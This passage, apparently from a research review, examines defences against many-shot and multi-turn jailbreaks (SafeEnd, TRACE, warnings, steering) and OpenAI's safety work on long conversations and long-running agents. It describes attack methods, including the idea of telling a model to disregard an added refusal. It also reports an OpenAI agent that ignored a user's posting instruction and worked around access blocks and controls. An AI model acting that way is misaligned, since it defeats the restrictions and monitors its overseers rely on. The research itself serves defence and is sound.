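The line may not stay straight either. Arora and colleagues compared several curve shapes by fitting each to the first 5 per cent of the data and predicting the rest. Their own formula had an average error of 4.9 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent for the power law and 11.4 per cent for a modified power law that Anil and colleagues had also proposed. The three did almost equally well when fitted to all the data, so a curve can match every tested length and still predict longer ones poorly. This comparison used very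 small models and artificial data, so the ranking may differ for Llama.

### Do the results conflict?

Anil and colleagues trained on at most 10 examples and tested on up to 30, so they measured whether the defence generalises to longer prompts than those in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 examples and tested on at most 48, all within the lengths the model had already seen. Both results could be correct if training flattens the curve within the trained range and the decline resumes beyond it.

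Ackerman and Panickssery instead attribute their success to the training prompts with made-up markers. They write that without these prompts, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Model size could also matter. Anil and colleagues found that larger models learn faster from examples, so an 8-billion-parameter model may have less of that ability for training to suppress.

Meta's claim is compatible with either study, because Meta might have trained on prompts as long as the ones it tested. If the defence holds only up to the training length, a developer whose model has a million-token context window would have to train on attacks that long, and long training examples take a lot of compute.

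Researchers could settle much of this with a fairly cheap experiment: train one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on prompts of up to 50 examples and another on up to 500, then test both on prompts of 1 to 750 examples. The model can read somewhere between 750 and 1,000 examples of the length that Ackerman and Panickssery used. If the first copy's resistance began to fall soon after 50 examples and the second's soon after 500, the defence would depend on the prompt length used in training. If both held steady, Ackerman and Panickssery's more optimistic reading would be much stronger. Repeating the test without the made-up markers would check their explanation.

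### Newer models

Many-shot attacks on their own succeed less often against some newer models. Chen and colleagues treat the attack as a kind of temporary fine-tuning and counter it by adding a safety example at run time. They also tested models without that defence, and attacks with 256 examples succeeded 10.7 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1 per cent on DeepSeek-V3. Anil and colleagues reported 61 per cent for Claude 2.0 with 205 examples, but they used different questions and a different judge. The rates for both newer models were still rising with the number of examples, so whatever their developers did had not removed the effect of length.

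Length also matters for models that accept images. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) uses a theory close to Arora and colleagues' to predict attack success from the number of harmful examples and their ratio to harmless ones. The predictions held across several such models.

The leading models of 2026 have been tested broadly for resistance to attack, but apparently no one has published a curve showing how that resistance changes with prompt length. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a search for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that succeed more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one area of misuse. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These headline results compare models but don't show the effect of prompt length. An attack that worked half the time with 2,000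 examples would have fallen below the threshold and not been counted. A model's good result could also owe as much to separate filters as to its training.

Outsiders may find it difficult to produce better evidence. Anil and colleagues left Google's models out of their comparison because Google did not provide the probabilities the calculation requires. Without those, a tester has to count successful attacks, which is uninformative for a model that fails once in ten thousand attempts. Developers can read the probabilities for their own models, and could publish how well those models resist prompts with 10, 100 and 1,000 bad examples without releasing the prompts.

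## Can an addition at run time replace long safety training?

Against many-shot attacks, adding a short text at the end of the prompt seems to work about as well as the best published training. Chen and colleagues report that adding one fixed example of a refused request cut the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 63.5 to 4.2 per cent, without changing the model's weights. However, the evidence covers only deliberate attacks, and their explanation for the result doesn't fit how these models process text.

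### One refused request after the question

In a method called SafeEnd, whoever hosts the model adds a short invented exchange after the user's last message. In this exchange, a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines. The same exchange is used for every model and every attack.

Chen and colleagues tested SafeEnd on four models, and a guard model, Llama Guard 3, judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of many-shot attacks that succeeded on requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. MTSA and MUSE are the two methods that train against multi-turn attacks. In-context defence adds ten sample refusals to the prompt, and goal prioritisation has the model write and rank five candidate answers.

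| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 39.5 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| MTSA | 28.0 | 16.5 | – | – |
| MUSE | 25.0 | 14.5 | – | – |
| In-context defence | 55.0 | 34.0 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Goal prioritisation | 52.0 | 31.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| SafeEnd | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

SafeEnd easily beat both trained defences, but neither of those defences was designed for many-shot prompts. A fairer comparison would be with the fine-tuning by Ackerman and Panickssery, which almost eliminated failures in the same Llama model. However, the two studies used different questions and judges, so their results don't show which method works better.

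The wording of the attack prompts may also have helped the defence, because every harmful question among the bad examples began with "How can I", as does the question in SafeEnd's refused request. An attacker could phrase the examples differently, or add a line telling the model to disregard the exchange that follows. Chen and colleagues list more adaptive attackers as future work.

SafeEnd did even better against two multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming. Their success rates fell to zero on all four models and both sets of requests, including a case where Crescendo had succeeded every time against GPT-4o. This is surprising for a defence designed around many-shot prompts. A refusal placed just before the answer may be very effective. It's also possible that some answers addressed the added exchange instead of the user's request, and the judge would have marked those answers as safe.

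### Longer attacks and harmless use

The defence did not weaken as the attack grew from 32 to 256 examples. The attack succeeded at most about 4.2 per cent of the time against Llama, 3.5 against Qwen, 2.1 against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 against DeepSeek-V3. Without the defence, its success rate against Qwen rose from 22.0 to 39.5 per cent over the same range. The paper labels the undefended Llama and Qwen figures in the table above as results for 32 examples, but they may come from longer attacks.

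These prompts were probably not very long by current standards. Chen and colleagues report average prompt lengths of 1,647 to 5,330 tokens, mostly for models other than the ones in their main tests. If DeepSeek-V3's average prompt of 4,357 tokens held 256 examples, each would have only 17 tokens, too few for a question and a bulleted answer, so the averages must come from attacks with far fewer examples. Even the 32,000 tokens that Ackerman and Panickssery estimated for 256 examples would fill only 3 per cent of a million-token window.

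SafeEnd made the models refuse slightly more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look harmful, the refusal rate rose from 9.0 to 9.2 per cent for Llama and from 19.3 to 19.7 per cent for Qwen. On OKTest, a similar test, it rose from 8.0 to 8.4 per cent for Llama and doubled from 1.6 to 3.2 per cent for Qwen.

Scores on long-document tasks also barely changed:

| Model | Loong, before → after | LongBench v2, before → after |
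|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.4 → 28.0 | 27.0 → 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.4 → 31.0 | 30.0 → 29.8 |
| GPT-4o | 56.0 → 55.8 | 54.2 → 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5 → 57.0 | 63.3 → 62.6 |

The results for the larger models are more informative. Llama already scored little better than guessing on LongBench v2, so its score had little room to fall. Gemini's score started far higher and dropped by less than a point.

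Neither kind of test combines a harmless request with a long passage of harmful text, as a content moderator's prompt might. Nobody has reported how often a model declines such a request when SafeEnd adds a refusal after it.

With 64 examples in the prompt, SafeEnd added only about 0.05 seconds to each answer from Llama, compared with 7.5 seconds for goal prioritisation. MTSA took 5.5 hours to train and MUSE took 4.2.

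### The proposed explanation

The view of a many-shot attack as temporary fine-tuning, which led Chen and colleagues to SafeEnd, rests on four steps:

1. A model's internal representation of a harmful request normally lies in a region associated with refusal.
2. Each bad example in the prompt moves that representation, much as fine-tuning on the same example would.
3. After enough examples, the representation looks like that of a harmless request, and the model answers.
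4. The refused request acts as a fine-tuning step in the opposite direction and moves the representation back.

The researchers measured the movement in steps 2 and 3, but only for short attacks. They recorded the internal state at the last token of the prompt in Llama and Qwen, with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 bad examples before the same request. They reduced each state to two dimensions, chosen to capture the main differences among a set of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. As the number of examples rose from 1 to 16, the states moved in order from among those of the harmful prompts to among those of the harmless ones.

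This is good evidence that bad examples gradually change how the model represents a request. It doesn't show that the change resembles fine-tuning, and it stops at half the length of the shortest attack in the main tests.

The comparison with fine-tuning comes from a calculation. Let *N* be the number of bad examples, η the step size, and *g*₁ to *g*ₙ the effect that the training gradient from each example would have on the representation. The first-order approximation, which ignores interactions between the steps, is:

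shift ≈ −(η ÷ *N*) × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)

The paper's calculation assumes that reading the examples is equivalent to a fine-tuning step, then works out what that step would do. It therefore doesn't prove that reading examples moves the representation in the direction fine-tuning would, although the paper presents it as a proof.

Dividing by *N* is also a problem because it makes the shift an average. Sixteen similar examples would then move the representation no further than one, unless the step size grew with the number of examples, but the measured drift did grow as examples were added. An average would also give one refusal among 256 bad examples a weight of only 1/257. Chen and colleagues suggest that a refusal has an unusually large effect because safety training maps many different harmful requests to a small region. They did not measure the size of either effect.

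### Text after the question can't change the question

Step 4 has a more basic problem. Models such as Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, and the representation of each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Adding an exchange after the user's request therefore doesn't change the representation of any token in the request, so the refusal can't move those representations back.

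The effect has to arise later, at the tokens of the added exchange and at the point where the answer begins, where the model can draw on the bad examples, the request and the refusal together. The explanation could be restated in terms of the representation where the answer begins, but the existing measurements do not test that version, because Chen and colleagues recorded the drift at the end of the request and not after adding the refusal.

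Their test of position is more helpful. They placed the same exchange at three points in the prompt and attacked Llama with HarmBench requests:

| Position of the refused request | Many-shot success (%) | Crescendo success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No refused request | 63.5 | 77.0 |
| Start | 58.0 | 71.5 |
| Middle | 42.5 | 55.8 |
| End | 4.2 | 0.0 |

Placing the refusal before the request, at the start or in the middle, lets it change the request's representation, but this helped only modestly. Placing it at the end almost stopped the attack, even though it can't change the request's representation from there. This is strong evidence that SafeEnd doesn't work by restoring that representation.

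A simpler possibility is that recent text strongly influences what the model writes next. The model can't just be copying the refusal, because it still answers harmless questions. Perhaps it can still recognise a harmful request, and a nearby refusal makes it more likely to refuse. To test this, researchers could record the model's internal representation at the start of its answer, with and without the added refusal, for attacks of 1 to 256 examples. They could also replace the added refusal with a harmless exchange of the same length, or with a plain sentence asking the model to decline harmful requests. If the plain sentence worked equally well, there would be little reason to think the example acts as training.

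### Does learning from a prompt resemble gradient descent?

SafeEnd's explanation draws on the theory that in-context learning resembles gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists this as one of the main accounts of in-context learning. Another treats it as Bayesian inference, which is the basis of Arora and colleagues' work on many-shot attacks.

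The evidence that models perform gradient descent during in-context learning is clearest in small, artificial settings. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) cites several experiments in which models trained on random linear-regression problems seemed to learn to do this. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) says it is still "a topic of debate" whether language models trained on ordinary text do the same.

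The theorem behind SafeEnd's account comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. It concerns a single block of a model, in which attention gathers information from the context and passes it to a layer with weights *W*. Let *a* be the output of attention without the context, and δ the amount that the context adds. Removing the context and changing the weights by the following amount gives exactly the same output:

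Δ*W* = (*W*δ)*a*ᵀ ÷ ‖*a*‖²

Suppose *W*, *a* and δ are single numbers instead of matrices, with *W* = 2, *a* = 3 and δ = 1. With the context, the layer computes 2 × (3 + 1) = 8. Without the context, the formula raises *W* by 2/3 to 2⅔, and the layer computes 2⅔ × 3, which is also 8.

The result is exact, but it holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained model, so it doesn't show that the model is learning. Dherin and colleagues point out that any series of added updates can be written as gradient descent on some loss. They show a match with real training only for a simplified form of attention and for small regression models.

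The required change also depends on the token being processed. If *a* were 6 in the example above, *W* would have to rise by 1/3 instead of 2/3. Fine-tuning produces a single set of weights that is used for every question, so a prompt full of bad examples is not equivalent to fine-tuning in that sense. However, Dherin and colleagues find that in a one-layer model trained on regression, a single change can approximate the effect of a context over many queries.

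Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue against applying the theory to real language models. Earlier demonstrations used models that were trained specifically to learn from examples or whose weights were chosen by hand. One such construction needs more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, which is far from true of LLaMA-7B.

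Shen and colleagues also use the order of the examples to test whether in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, while in-context learning is very sensitive to order. In their tests on LLaMA-7B, the two procedures also changed the model's outputs differently. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis, although the SafeEnd paper cites them in support of it.

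SafeEnd's own results support the same objection. The formula for the shift adds up the examples, so it predicts that a refusal will help equally wherever it is placed. But moving the refusal from the start to the end cut the attack success rate from 58.0 to 4.2 per cent. Training on one example at a time does depend on order, so a looser comparison with fine-tuning could still be right.

The defence may work even if the theory is wrong, but without a reliable theory there is little basis for predicting what happens at 4,000 examples, roughly the number a million-token window could hold.

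### Safety instructions near the end

A developer can also repeat a safety instruction in plain words. In the best measured case, Anil and colleagues placed a warning around the user's text, and this nearly stopped a 205-example attack on Claude 2.0. At about 270 tokens per example, the attack was about 55,000 tokens long, well above SafeEnd's published averages.

Anil and colleagues added a warning to the start and end of prompts containing 8 to 205 examples. In a paragraph at the start, they told the model that the coming question might be a trick or might be harmless, and that it was free to refuse. In a line at the end, they told it to "only reply if it does not conflict with your principles". The warning kept the attack's success rate low across the whole range.

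They did not test the two parts separately, so the closing line may have produced most of the effect. Placing sample refusals at the start gave weak results in both studies, which also suggests this. Chen and colleagues did not include this warning in their comparisons, so it is unclear whether an example of a refusal works any better than a one-line reminder.

According to its post on the attack, Anthropic had more success with defences that classify a prompt and then modify it. Adding the warning only to suspicious prompts would limit the effect on ordinary users, but this requires a classifier that can recognise the attack at full length.

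### Steering the model's internal state

Activation steering changes the model's internal state directly. *AdaSteer* (2025) gives the usual formula:

*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

Here *h* is the internal state at one layer and token, *v* is a direction associated with some behaviour, and λ sets the steering strength. Researchers usually find *v* by taking the average state on examples with the behaviour and subtracting the average on examples without it. Unlike adding text, steering requires access to the model's internals.

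The results against many-shot prompts are poor. Ackerman and Panickssery tested attacks of up to 48 examples, within 8,192 tokens. They used directions that distinguish the model's own text from other text, or user messages from assistant messages, and found no layer or strength that stopped the attack without side effects.

They then fine-tuned the model with the added signals so that it could learn what they meant. The model learned to identify tokens marked as the assistant's, but this did not help it refuse many-shot attacks. No version reliably did better than fine-tuning alone. The signals in these experiments all marked who was speaking, so a direction tied to refusal might work better.

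*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes a learned form of steering that is meant to act strongly on attacks and hardly at all on harmless prompts. It reports better resistance to several attacks, including one that puts a few examples in the prompt, but this doesn't show whether the method would resist an attack with hundreds of examples. Attacks optimised against the steered model succeeded more often than attacks prepared without knowledge of the defence.

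### When there is no attack to counter

Many failures on long inputs involve no attack, and a sample refusal may not help with them. Reminding a model to decline requests for hacking advice won't help it find the one clause in a 90,000-token contract that forbids sharing customer records. It also won't help the model piece together the scattered requests in the harder test by Fu and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tool use, gradual changes of intent and personalised context may involve other mechanisms. Their multi-turn results suggest that a late refusal can help when a conversation ends in a recognisably harmful request, but don't show whether it helps when the last message looks harmless.

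General safety text also can't replace a deployer's own rules. If a customer-service model must never disclose account details, the host would have to repeat that rule near the end of the input. This would take little compute, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Anil and colleagues tried it, since both added general text about harmful requests. A useful experiment would place a harmless-looking rule at the start of inputs of 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 tokens, repeat it at the end in half the runs, and count how often the model breaks it.

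## How are models kept safe through long conversations?

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to connect a user's latest request with warning signs from earlier in the conversation, and gives it short notes about dangerous exchanges in previous chats. Academic researchers have found that training a model on single requests can make it harder to attack over several turns. Both report large gains, but OpenAI rarely states how long its test conversations are, and the academic tests used no more than about 16,000 tokens.

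### OpenAI's admission and its first fix

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its training should prevent. OpenAI published this after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. It gave no failure rate and didn't say how long a conversation has to be before the problem appears. The statement is still useful evidence because OpenAI can see how its models behave in real use and had little to gain by exaggerating the problem.

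In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations, and clinicians wrote ideal responses and rated the model's responses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions. The scores below are the percentages of responses that an automated grader marked as acceptable under OpenAI's policies.

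| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on the model | 50.7 | 97.6 |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3 | 92.6 |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4 | 93.3 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5 | 89.0 |

These tests probably make the update look better than it is. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older version was bound to score low, and almost any change in behaviour would have raised the score. OpenAI also doesn't break down the results by conversation length.

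OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a separate test using long conversations based on real situations and selected because a model was likely to fail in them. OpenAI estimates that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". According to a chart caption, the October model was safer than its predecessor when users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide, and its safety held up better as conversations went on. The text doesn't define reliability or give the number of turns or tokens that counts as "longer".

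Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 responses also found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so a score in the high nineties from an automated grader may be partly due to the model having learned one particular set of guidelines.

### Two ways to test a long conversation

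OpenAI's pre-release tests are typically very long conversations in which earlier turns contain bad replies from past models, according to its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The new model has to respond well despite that history. This directly tests whether concessions earlier in a conversation sway the model, and it somewhat resembles a many-shot attack. But the bad replies came from other models, and the new model might never have made them.

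On these tests, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse in mental health and emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5, but better than the August version. Early measurements in live use suggested a slight improvement in mental health, though with low statistical confidence. A fix in one model may therefore not fully carry over to the next.

In the other kind of test, a realistic but adversarial simulated user responds to each of the model's replies, so a bad reply can lead to a worse one. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate extended conversations, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported results. The table shows the percentage of messages that complied with policy for four versions of the Instant model.

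| Subject of the conversation | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 84.2 | 97.6 | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 97.6 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| Mental health | 81.8 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |

The percentage of replies that comply with policy doesn't determine how many long conversations contain a violation. If 91.3 per cent of replies about self-harm comply and failures are independent, about 60 per cent of ten-reply conversations will contain at least one violation. If the failures are all in a few conversations where every reply fails, the figure could be as low as 9 per cent. A developer could resolve this ambiguity by reporting the share of conversations with any violation and the turn at which the first one occurs.

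The self-harm score peaked with GPT-5.2 Instant and has since fallen, although OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant as largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI ran these tests again for its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6. Tests with simulated users can also miss behavior that appears in deployment. For example, OpenAI found that an internal model built to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not caught.

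### Connecting a request with earlier warning signs

Some requests are dangerous only because of what came before them. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that a former colleague ruined his life and deserves to suffer. Forty messages later, he asks how to find out what time someone leaves work. The question is ordinary on its own, so a model that judges only the latest message will answer it.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes to the company's policies and training, made with advice from mental health experts, so that ChatGPT recognises warning signs as they accumulate and takes them into account when it answers. The model can then refuse the dangerous part of a request, try to calm the situation, or direct the user to help. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The post doesn't describe the training examples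 or their length, so it is unclear whether the model learned from long conversations or from shorter ones with the same structure.

The man might also ask his question in a new chat the next day, where the model can't see the earlier threat. For this, OpenAI developed safety summaries, which work in four steps:

1. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about the worrying part of a conversation.
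2. The system keeps the note for a limited time.
3. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern to which the note is relevant, the system makes it available to ChatGPT.
4. ChatGPT, which has also been trained to use such notes, takes the history into account in its answer.

The company creates these notes only in rare, high-risk situations and does not use them to personalise answers. Experts advised on when to write a note, how much past conversation it should cover and how long it should remain relevant.

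#### What the reported gains mean

In long single conversations, OpenAI reports that "safe-response performance improved by 50%" for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. All four figures come from internal tests of difficult cases. In its post, OpenAI doesn't give the starting scores or say whether the gains are relative or in percentage points.

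Even so, the 50 per cent figure limits what the starting score could have been. If the share of safe responses rose by half, it can't have started above 67 per cent. If it rose by 50 percentage points, it can't have started above 50 per cent. On either reading, the model failed at least a third of the long self-harm cases before the update. (If OpenAI means that failures fell by half, the figure sets no such limit.)

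That starting point is much worse than the 95 per cent reliability reported seven months earlier. Both results may be right, because the October chart covers users who ask for self-harm instructions, while the later test includes requests whose meaning depends on earlier messages. If so, a model can reliably handle an explicit dangerous request, even late in a conversation, but miss one whose danger is clear only from earlier messages. Fu and colleagues found a similar gap between requests written out in full and requests that a model had to piece together.

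The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, across more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary could lead ChatGPT to treat an innocent user as a risk, and the user couldn't see why. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without summaries, but everyday chats are unlikely to reveal much over-refusal. Conversations with a crime writer, or with a woman asking how to support a suicidal friend, would be a harder test, and the post gives no results for such users.

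OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger comes from the broader context instead of an explicit request, and makes fewer unnecessary refusals. That context can be brief, though, so the improvement may not extend to long conversations.

### TRACE: training on single requests

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, took nearly the opposite approach and used no conversations in training. They reasoned that many different conversations can lead to the same harmful answer, so training that makes the answer unlikely after a direct request might also make it unlikely after several turns of preparation.

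The training set has only 400 examples, each with a harmful request, a safe response and a rejected response. The method gives more weight in training to some tokens within a single response than to others. It doesn't trace a late failure back to earlier turns, as its full name, Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure, might suggest.

#### Giving weight to the start of a refusal

A refusal such as "I cannot help" becomes recognisable at "cannot", but the model began it with "I". TRACE therefore gives earlier tokens some of the credit for what follows.

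To score each token, Li and colleagues compare two fixed models. One is the original model, and the other is a copy of it from which someone has removed the internal direction associated with refusal. The score of token *j* is the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities they give it:

*r*ⱼ = log π(original) − log π(refusal removed)

A high score means the token is much more likely in a model that can refuse. TRACE then works backwards from the end of the response, adding to each token's score a fraction λ of the total for the token after it:

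*G*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ + λ*G*ⱼ₊₁

Suppose the scores for "I", "cannot" and "help" are 1.2, 2 and 0, and λ is 0.5, the value used in the main tests. The total is 0 for "help", 2 for "cannot" and 1.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.2 for "I". "I" now ranks highest, although its own score was lower than that of "cannot". TRACE converts these totals into weights and combines them with several smaller adjustments. It then trains the model to reproduce the safe response, with more emphasis on the tokens that have high weights.

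In the rejected response, TRACE picks up to ten positions where the model's probability of producing the rejected token has risen most relative to the original model. At each position, it trains against that token and up to ten of the most likely alternatives, because otherwise the model could give the same harmful answer in slightly different words. Some of these alternatives may be harmless, since the method selects them by probability, not meaning.

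The final part of TRACE penalizes the size of the training gradient, which is meant to limit damage to the model's other abilities. Many safety methods protect those abilities by mixing in harmless examples, but TRACE doesn't need them. Training Llama-3.1-8B took about three hours on one H200 processor.

#### Why should this carry over to a conversation?

Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation:

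risk ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × *B* + *L*

*B* measures the risk the original model would pose in the same conversations, and ρ is the share of that risk for which training included a matching request. Δ measures how much training suppressed the harmful tokens after that request, and ε measures how differently the model may behave when the same intent comes at the end of a conversation. *L* is any new risk outside the matched cases.

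Suppose ρ is 0.8, Δ is 2, ε is 0.5 and *L* is zero. The limit is then 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.37), or about 49 per cent of *B*. If ε rises to 1, the expression in the inner brackets becomes zero and the limit rises to *B*. So the guarantee depends on the model treating a long conversation much like the direct request it trained on, and it is doubtful that models do this with long inputs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ε, ρ and *L* may all change with the number of turns, and their attack results don't measure them.

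The theory also fits some conversations better than others. In the example of the former colleague, the answer to the last question would be harmless if given to most users. Training against a fixed set of harmful answers doesn't teach a model to recognize when an ordinary answer has become dangerous.

#### Results

The researchers tested five models against seven multi-turn attacks. The table shows the average percentage of attacks that succeeded, meaning that at least one reply in the conversation was judged harmful.

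| Model | Original | Best other method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3 | 53.1 | 26.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9 | 58.9 | 27.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4 | 49.9 | 27.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | Unclear | 42.8 | 29.5 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.1 | 54.7 | 34.4 |

Attacks succeeded least often against TRACE in all 35 combinations of model and attack. The weighting of early tokens seems to matter most. Without it, the average attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 27.1 to 50.4 per cent. The average was 43.6 per cent when each token received only its own score (λ = 0) and 40.3 per cent when λ was 0.9, so giving too much credit to distant tokens also weakens the defence.

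The exact size of the advantage is less certain. The paper reports the same scores for the original Qwen-3.5-27B and the original Llama-3.1-8B on all seven attacks, almost certainly because of a copying error. W-DOOR, a competing method, has the same scores on Qwen-3.6-27B and Llama-3.1-8B for six of the seven attacks. Li and colleagues also chose their settings for Llama using results on the same attacks they report, although they used similar settings for the other models without a separate search.

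The study trained all the competing methods, including X-Boundary, on the same 400 single requests, although X-Boundary's developers had used multi-turn data. The study therefore shows that TRACE makes good use of single requests, but not that it works better than training on real conversations.

#### The cost in over-refusal

The improvement in safety made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more harmless requests. On the safe prompts in XSTest, its refusal rate rose from 5.5 per cent to 17.2 per cent. A setting of the gradient penalty, its radius, controls the trade-off:

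| Penalty radius | Average attack success (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 31.3 | 12.2 |
| 0.05 (used in the main tests) | 27.1 | 17.2 |
| 0.1 | 25.6 | 22.9 |
| 0.2 | 23.6 | 47.5 |

The smallest radius looks like the best choice for most uses. It halves the original model's attack success rate. Moving to the largest radius stops fewer than 8 more attacks in a hundred but makes the model refuse almost half of all harmless requests. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than 2 points across the same range, so a developer who checked only such scores could easily miss the increase in refusals.

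Li and colleagues measured over-refusal only for Llama and only on single prompts. Nobody has reported how often a model trained with TRACE refuses a harmless request at the end of a long conversation about, say, medication or crime.

### Many turns can still be a short input

Most of the conversations used to test TRACE were short. The table shows each attack's typical number of turns and its success rate on Llama-3.1-8B before and after training.

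| Attack | Median turns | Original (%) | TRACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 3 | 40.4 | 18.9 |
| MHJ | 4 | 68.0 | 22.8 |
| SafeDialBench | 5 | 43.4 | 17.6 |
| ActorAttack | 6 | 58.2 | 22.1 |
| STAR | 7 | 61.3 | 43.3 |
| Crescendo | 10 | 56.0 | 31.3 |
| X-Teaming | 70 | 91.8 | 34.0 |

The models ran with a context limit of 16,384 tokens, under 2 per cent of a million-token window. Only a few MHJ conversations exceeded that limit. A 70-turn conversation would fit only if each question and answer together averaged 234 tokens or fewer, so the X-Teaming figure is probably a total across several separate attempts at the same goal. Training examples were at most 512 tokens long for the three smaller models and 1,280 for the two larger ones.

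More turns also give an attacker more chances, even if the model doesn't become less safe as the conversation grows. If each reply has a 2 per cent chance of being harmful, an attack succeeds about 11 per cent of the time over 6 turns and 76 per cent of the time over 70. This may explain much of X-Teaming's success against the original Llama. Li and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that attackers can get much of the advantage of multi-turn attacks by trying variations of a single prompt.

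TRACE is good evidence that training on single requests can carry over to short conversations with a determined attacker, but it offers little evidence about conversations that have run for weeks. The study of long adversarial conversations described earlier is more relevant because it tracked the decline in safety from turn to turn. OpenAI's tests with bad replies already in the conversation history are probably the closest to very long real conversations, but OpenAI hasn't published their lengths, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they cover 10,000 tokens or 200,000.

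Safety summaries avoid part of the length problem because ChatGPT receives only a few sentences about an earlier conversation, however long it was. Like the refusal SafeEnd adds, these sentences can influence the answer without changing the long text. But the model that writes the summary still has to find the warning signs in the original conversation, and OpenAI doesn't report how often it misses them or how long a conversation it can process reliably.

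## How are agents kept to their instructions over long runs?

OpenAI reports that training a model to remember its instructions kept it aligned for longer during extended runs, but it has published no figures. Two narrower methods have measured results. One trains an agent to stop when a series of requests adds up to something harmful, and it works well on runs of about ten actions. The other protects standing rules from deletion when software shortens an agent's history, and in tests it prevented most of the rule-breaking that followed such deletions.

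### OpenAI's paused model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it took unauthorised actions, and OpenAI paused access. The model often kept trying when a restriction blocked it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user.

In one case, the user told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model instead followed the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, which were to submit on GitHub. It spent about an hour getting past a block on outside access. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem and worked around the control that stopped it.

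Better memory might have prevented the GitHub post if the model had lost track of the user's instruction. But the model may instead have remembered the instruction and given the benchmark's rules more weight. Forgetting doesn't explain the other case, because the model wrote in its reasoning that it was getting around the control.

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering their instructions during long runs. Training them to remember better "led to a model that remained aligned through longer rollouts". The company doesn't report the training method, the length of the runs or the size of the improvement.

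OpenAI also built new evaluations before it restored access, added a monitor that watches whole runs and can pause them, and gave users better ways to inspect the model's work. It then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

The replay can't isolate the effect of the memory training. It mainly tests the monitor, since the model still attempted every action the monitor caught. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always attempt the same action in a replay. Because OpenAI chose tasks that had gone wrong, some would probably have gone better the second time by chance. The company had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed, but all the changes were in place by then.

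### What training to remember instructions could involve

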